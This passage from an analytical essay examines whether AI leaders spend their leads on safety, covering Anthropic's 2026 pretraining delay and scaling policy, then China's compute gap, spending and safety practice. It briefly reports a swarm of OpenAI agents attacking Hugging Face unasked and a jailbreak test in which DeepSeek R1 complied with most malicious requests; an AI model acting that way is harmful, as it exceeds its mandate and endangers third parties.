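If that account is right, OpenAI promised much more safety research during its long lead and then didn't provide the resources for it. This is evidence against assuming that a leader will use its lead for safety. But it comes from only one company, which may not have felt secure while Google was working to catch up.

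### A rule that depends on having a lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, takes the position of its competitors into account. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

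Version 3.0 replaced that approach in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". When the policy came out, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.4, from July 2026.

An Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones, but the employee admits that Anthropic had given the impression it would pause alone. A critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

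A rule of this kind puts the safe-lead argument into practice, but it applies only to a company that is well ahead of all the others. If several companies adopted the rule and were running close together, none would have to pause, even though danger in the one-shot race models is greatest when rivals know that the race is close. Anthropic also has to judge its own lead, and a company that didn't want to pause could decide that its rivals were too near.

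The rule also assumes that a company far ahead is most able to hold back. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that are tied may hold back at a level of risk where a firm with a wide lead would keep racing.

### Anthropic's restraint in 2026

Leads were short in 2026. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches. This is the most direct claim by any leader to have spent a lead in this way, but it comes from the company itself, months after the event. A company can also keep using a withheld model for its own research, and so lose sales without losing as much of its technical lead.

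Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September Anthropic was winning the AI race and beating OpenAI "at its own game". Karpf doubts that a company in that position should decide how fast the industry moves. Whatever its effect on safety, a general slowdown could help the leader stay ahead.

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Delaying pretraining affects technical progress more directly than delaying a release does. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, reports that the company would wait longer if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by then. Anthropic had also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general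 release of new frontier models.

Anthropic moved some resources to safety and security. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's plan included moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) that dozens of engineers had already changed teams and that the transfer of more than 100 others was under way. The company also fixed over 18,000 security issues. But smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay.

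#### A lead, an incident or outside pressure

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the pretraining delay. But in his September essay, he gave two reasons why he had come to favor slowing down: AI's growing role in building its successors, and an episode in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. The delay was therefore partly an indirect response to such incidents.

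Outside pressure is harder to assess because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Tech Trenches found the delay in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, before its shares began trading on November 19 and Amodei announced the delay on November 30. In the prospectus, Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to its competitors. Investors worried about this would have pushed for speed. Yet the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index fund purchases may explain part of the rise.

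A lead would have made six weeks easier to give up, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose that moment. The company could also have used its lead to sell more or get further ahead. Amodei does rely on a lead when he discusses China. Mowshowitz summarizes him as saying the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and thinks the lead may be larger than Amodei believes.

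Romero reports that after the September essay, OpenAI followed Anthropic in committing to admit independent evaluators. When Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI could become. UA.News describes that proposal but doesn't mention a matching delay by OpenAI. Rivals may find it easier to copy a commitment to inspection than one that slows them down.

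#### How much fourteen days costs

Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The rule reduces Anthropic's lead only slightly. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If AI help doubles the pace of work, losing all of it for 14 days would set Anthropic back a week. The actual loss is smaller, since researchers can still use the previous model. By the same calculation, waiting 60 to 90 days would set the company back at most 30 to 45 days.

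Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the rule to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. He considers a case in which the whole period of greatest danger spans six more generations of Claude. The waits would then total 84 days and set Anthropic back by no more than six weeks, about as long as the pretraining delay.

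### Evidence that could settle the question

If developers spend their leads on safety, the share of computing power and staff they devote to it should rise when a lead widens and fall when it narrows. To test this, researchers would need those shares for several companies over several years, and a consistent measure of each company's lead. A count of employees moved to safety work is less informative without the total number of staff and what those employees worked on before.

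The amount and the share of computing power that a developer uses for safety research can move in opposite directions. Suppose its total computing power grows from 100 units to 300 while the share for safety falls from 10% to 6%. Safety research then has 18 units instead of 10, but everything else has 282 instead of 90. Whether the developer has become more careful depends on how much more safety work the stronger models need.

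The safe-lead argument could be tested using changes in a lead that the leader didn't cause, such as a rival's unexpectedly strong release. If the argument is right, the leader should cut back its planned safety work soon afterward. Comparing leaders with laggards would not be enough, because neglecting safety may be part of why a company is ahead. The experimental AI race had the same problem, since players got ahead by making unsafe moves.

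Companies would also have to define safety work the same way. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and also help it sell. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety research from its 14-day rule, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself what qualifies. Published goals don't solve this problem. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects, but a company can meet a goal like that with a large or small share of its resources.

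Outsiders also cannot confirm when a pause begins. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining. It accepts that something in the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators working inside the companies could record planned and actual training dates, and how computing power is divided, without publishing trade secrets. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, but Mowshowitz says that evaluators at the AI companies have not received the full employee-like access they were promised.

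## Chinese AI development under a compute gap

China's AI developers have far less computing power than their American rivals, so their behavior tests how a laggard responds to a wide gap. Three explanations make different predictions.

- If the gap discourages them, they should spend less, stop training frontier models (the most capable of their time) and turn to cheaper goals.
- If losing would be very costly, they should spend more, get more help from the government and take greater risks.
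- If they lack chips and not motivation, they should try hard but have less to show for it. They should bid up the price of whatever chips they can get, and cuts in supply should slow them down.

The last two can both be true, because high stakes affect how much a laggard wants to spend and a shortage affects what its money can buy.

### How wide the gap is

Researchers measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that could perform as many operations per second. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates China's capacity at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up four sources.

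| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The total, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, is about 14% of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. Its plausible range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million.

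Other counts are lower, partly because they are incomplete. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. In a later count, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because China's infrastructure is opaque.

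Whether the gap is widening depends on new supply, and Huawei is China's largest domestic supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's volume rises from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. That would raise Huawei's volume from 18% of Nvidia's to 25%. But Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

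According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. China's supply would have to grow as fast to keep its share, but Huawei's unit output is not quite doubling. The gap is probably widening, although the amount of computing power China gets from smuggled chips and foreign rentals is too uncertain to rule out a temporary gain.

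Huawei's main problem in making AI chips is memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But each finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China makes in small quantities. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory.

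Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that grew from about 19,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 to 81,000 in August. The site still has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a more optimistic claim, made by a Huawei executive in August 2025, that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions.

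### Chips that China turned away

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it began allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, and the chips faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the United States.

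Few US-approved H200s reached Chinese data centers. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported in May that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each but had received none. A source said the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter ending October 25, but then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* adds that several major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

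An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than two-thirds of what Huawei will produce in 2026, so China's shortage is partly its government's choice.

Even if China's government fears losing an AI race, it may be turning away so much computing power because it expects the United States to cut off supply again. It may prefer to guarantee Huawei customers now so that the country can do without Nvidia later. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported in December 2025 that Chinese regulators were considering import limits tied to purchases of domestic chips. This policy gives up some progress in AI models for a chance of independence in chips, and it could fail if Chinese factories can't increase their output fast enough.

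On November 16, 2026, the United States moved to limit sales of advanced chips to foreign data centers that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. ChinaTalk estimates that this kind of rented capacity is China's largest source of computing power, at more than a third of the total.

Export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train models, but they also give Chinese chipmakers a market with less foreign competition and therefore more reason to invest. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping the controls because Huawei can't catch up. If he is right about Huawei, the controls preserve an American lead by limiting what Chinese developers can do, without necessarily discouraging them.

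### Spending by companies and the state

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, spent 13.0 billion yuan on capital investment in the third quarter of 2025, 24% less than a year earlier (Tencent, 2025). The company said at the time that a chip shortage was holding back its cloud business, so the fall may have reflected limited supply rather than discouragement. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion), more than six times as much.

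The cost is large even for Tencent. Its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the quarter. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that it would have been positive without advance payments for computing power. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports that Tencent expects capital spending to stay near this level through 2027 and decline in 2028.

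Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Its free cash flow was also negative, and in August it launched a $10 billion share sale to pay for computing infrastructure. Alibaba had already promised to invest more than $53 billion over three years. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said spending would exceed that target, according to cash.ch's *Chinesischer KI-Boom*. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is privately held and publishes less. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to invest about 160 billion yuan in 2026, slightly more than in 2025.

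Capital spending is an imperfect measure of effort in the race. It rises when chips become more expensive, even if a company buys no more of them. A company that had stopped trying to build frontier models might also spend heavily to run existing models for paying customers. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in a year, and that growth alone would justify building data centers.

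But at least some of the money goes into better models. Tencent said its advance payments were partly for improving its own Hy models, and Alibaba announced in September that it was training Qwen 4, the next generation of its main model.

Government support is also growing. China set up a 344-billion-yuan fund for its chip industry in 2024 and a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI in early 2025. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a national program that aimed to raise the country's computing capacity to 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations per second) by 2025. That target covers ordinary computing as well as AI. The program began in early 2022, before the first American controls on AI chips, so China would have built much of this infrastructure even without the controls.

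The independent laboratories have much less money. Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, and MiniMax each raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* finds that both companies' expenses were two to three times their revenues, and that they spent more on computing power than on everything else combined. Both companies said they did not expect to make a profit in the foreseeable future. Anthropic's expenses exceeded its revenue by a similar factor, so heavy losses don't by themselves show that a lagging company is desperate.

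Chinese companies also have less to gain commercially, at least so far. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In a lottery contest, a contestant competing for a prize that small would spend little. Either Chinese investors expect far more revenue later, or something besides revenue motivates the spending.

### Who quit and who joined

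A few Chinese developers did leave the frontier. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training the largest models in early 2025, and Baichuan concentrated on medicine. The discouragement effect predicts such exits, but the rivals who discouraged these two companies were probably Chinese, because DeepSeek and Alibaba were by then giving away models that small companies couldn't match.

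Other companies also began developing models. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, released its first MiMo language model in April 2025 and a much larger one that December. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* questions whether that is technically plausible.

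The established laboratories kept releasing models too. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, V3.2 that December and V4 in 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and a version with stronger reasoning in November. Zhipu released three versions of its GLM model in the second half of 2025 and had reached GLM-5.3 by October 2026. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* reports that Moonshot has also advertised for staff to combine public cloud services with computing centers of its own, which suggests that the company does not plan to quit.

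Chip prices are a more direct test of whether developers have lost interest. After DeepSeek arranged for V4 to run on Huawei hardware, Chinese cloud companies rushed to order Huawei's 950PR chip, and its price reportedly rose by about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If the gap had discouraged these companies, Huawei would have struggled to sell chips weaker than Nvidia's. Buyers also accept worse software. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

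### What Chinese developers say

Chinese laboratory leaders have complained about access to chips for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the American rules of November 2026 would probably slow the development of the company's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. He also expected the rules to speed up the development of Chinese chips.

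These leaders are not confident of winning. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years. He said serving customers used most of his team's computing power. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap might be widening.

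Yet Alibaba's spending rose after Lin gave that estimate. A 20% chance of a very large prize may justify heavy spending, and a company that finishes second can still sell its models.

Executives also have an interest in blaming chips, since doing so excuses a disappointing product and helps them ask the government for supplies. DeepSeek's admission in its V3.2 technical report is harder to dismiss. The company wrote that the model had narrower world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

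### Why a short lag can mislead

China trails the United States by less in AI models than in computing power. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since 2023 the best Chinese model had trailed the best American one by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate is based on an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

More recent figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on its index of cyber skills was GLM-5.3, which matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. These figures are relevant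 to China because most of the strongest open models are Chinese, but they exclude closed Chinese models.

All these estimates also compare models that outsiders can test. When a leader holds a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos for several months in 2026, rivals look closer than they are.

If the leader speeds up and the lag stays at six months, the laggard must have sped up too. Chinese developers' results have evidently improved at nearly the American pace, but that doesn't require equal effort, because following takes less effort than leading. Suppose a leader tries ten methods, each requiring 10 units of effort, and only one works. A follower who learns which one worked can use 10 units instead of 100 and be just a few months late.

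Chinese laboratories can learn this in several ways. American and Chinese laboratories publish research, and Chinese laboratories can study one another's open models. Some may also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, and its accusation doesn't establish how much the exchanges improved their models.

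A developer that had given up on winning might therefore keep a short lag for years by copying cheaply. But a developer that was trying as hard as it could might also stay seven months behind, because it had too few chips to go first. Spending and chip prices are therefore better evidence than the lag alone of how hard a developer is trying.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links limited computing power in China to models that need less of it and that their developers release openly. Such models don't show whether a company has settled for a less demanding goal, because a company that was simply short of chips would design them too.

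### Safety practice

If laggards take more risks, Chinese developers should be less careful than American ones. Their safety practice does look weaker from outside. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, graded eight companies in December 2025. All three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored in the D range, while Anthropic and OpenAI got C+. But the American companies Meta and xAI also scored in the D range. The grades rely heavily on what companies publish, so a careful company that discloses little gets a lower grade.

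Tests of the models themselves avoid that problem. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the U.S. Department of Commerce, reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The evaluation covered only one Chinese company, and a rival government ran it.

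Chinese developers have made promises similar to those of American developers. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments that December. Chinese law also requires companies to register public chatbots and test them before release, although the tests focus more on illegal and politically sensitive content than on catastrophic accidents.

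Releasing a model openly is the clearest risk these companies take, because they can't withdraw the model if someone finds a dangerous use for it. Open release also helps a company with few chips win users, since the users supply their own computing power. A company that is short of computing power for its customers may have little left for safety tests, even if it isn't especially willing to take risks.

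None of this shows that being behind *causes* the weaker practice. Chinese and American developers also differ in the laws they face, their customers and their experience. A better test would be to follow the same developers through a change in their chip supply and see whether they shortened their safety testing when they fell further behind.

### How the predictions fared

The table compares what each explanation predicts with what Chinese developers and their government have done.

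| Observation | Discouragement | High stakes | Chip shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and Alibaba sharply raised investment | Contradicts it | Fits | Fits |
| A few smaller developers stopped training the largest models | Fits | Contradicts it, unless they left because of Chinese rivals | Fits, if they could not get enough chips |
| Prices of weaker Chinese chips rose | Contradicts it | Fits | Fits best |
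| Beijing held back H200 imports | Says little | Fits only if independence matters more than speed | Makes the shortage partly deliberate |
| Developers released efficient, open models | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Models trailed by about seven months | Fits, if copying is cheap | Fits | Fits, if copying offsets the shortage |
| Safety practice looks weaker | Says little | Fits | Fits, if testing competes for chips |

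The discouragement effect fits the evidence worst. Spending rose, when discouragement should have reduced it. Few companies dropped out, and most of those were also losing to Chinese rivals. The best remaining evidence for the effect is the move toward efficient models, which a chip shortage explains equally well.

The high-stakes explanation correctly predicts the spending and state support, but ordinary business motives could account for much of the spending, since a fast-growing cloud market would attract investment even if nobody in China feared an American victory. The explanation also predicts greater risk-taking, which remains unproven.

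A chip shortage explains the most, but it has not kept output low, because Chinese developers have found ways to follow with less computing power. It has instead slowed training, narrowed their models' knowledge, and forced laboratories to divert computing power from research to customers.

The American rules of November 2026 provide a further test. If losing access to rented chips discourages Chinese companies, they should cut their AI budgets, but if it only leaves them short of chips, they should keep spending and buy more Chinese ones. In its first response, on November 18, two days after the rules came out, Tencent said it would keep capital spending near its peak through 2027.
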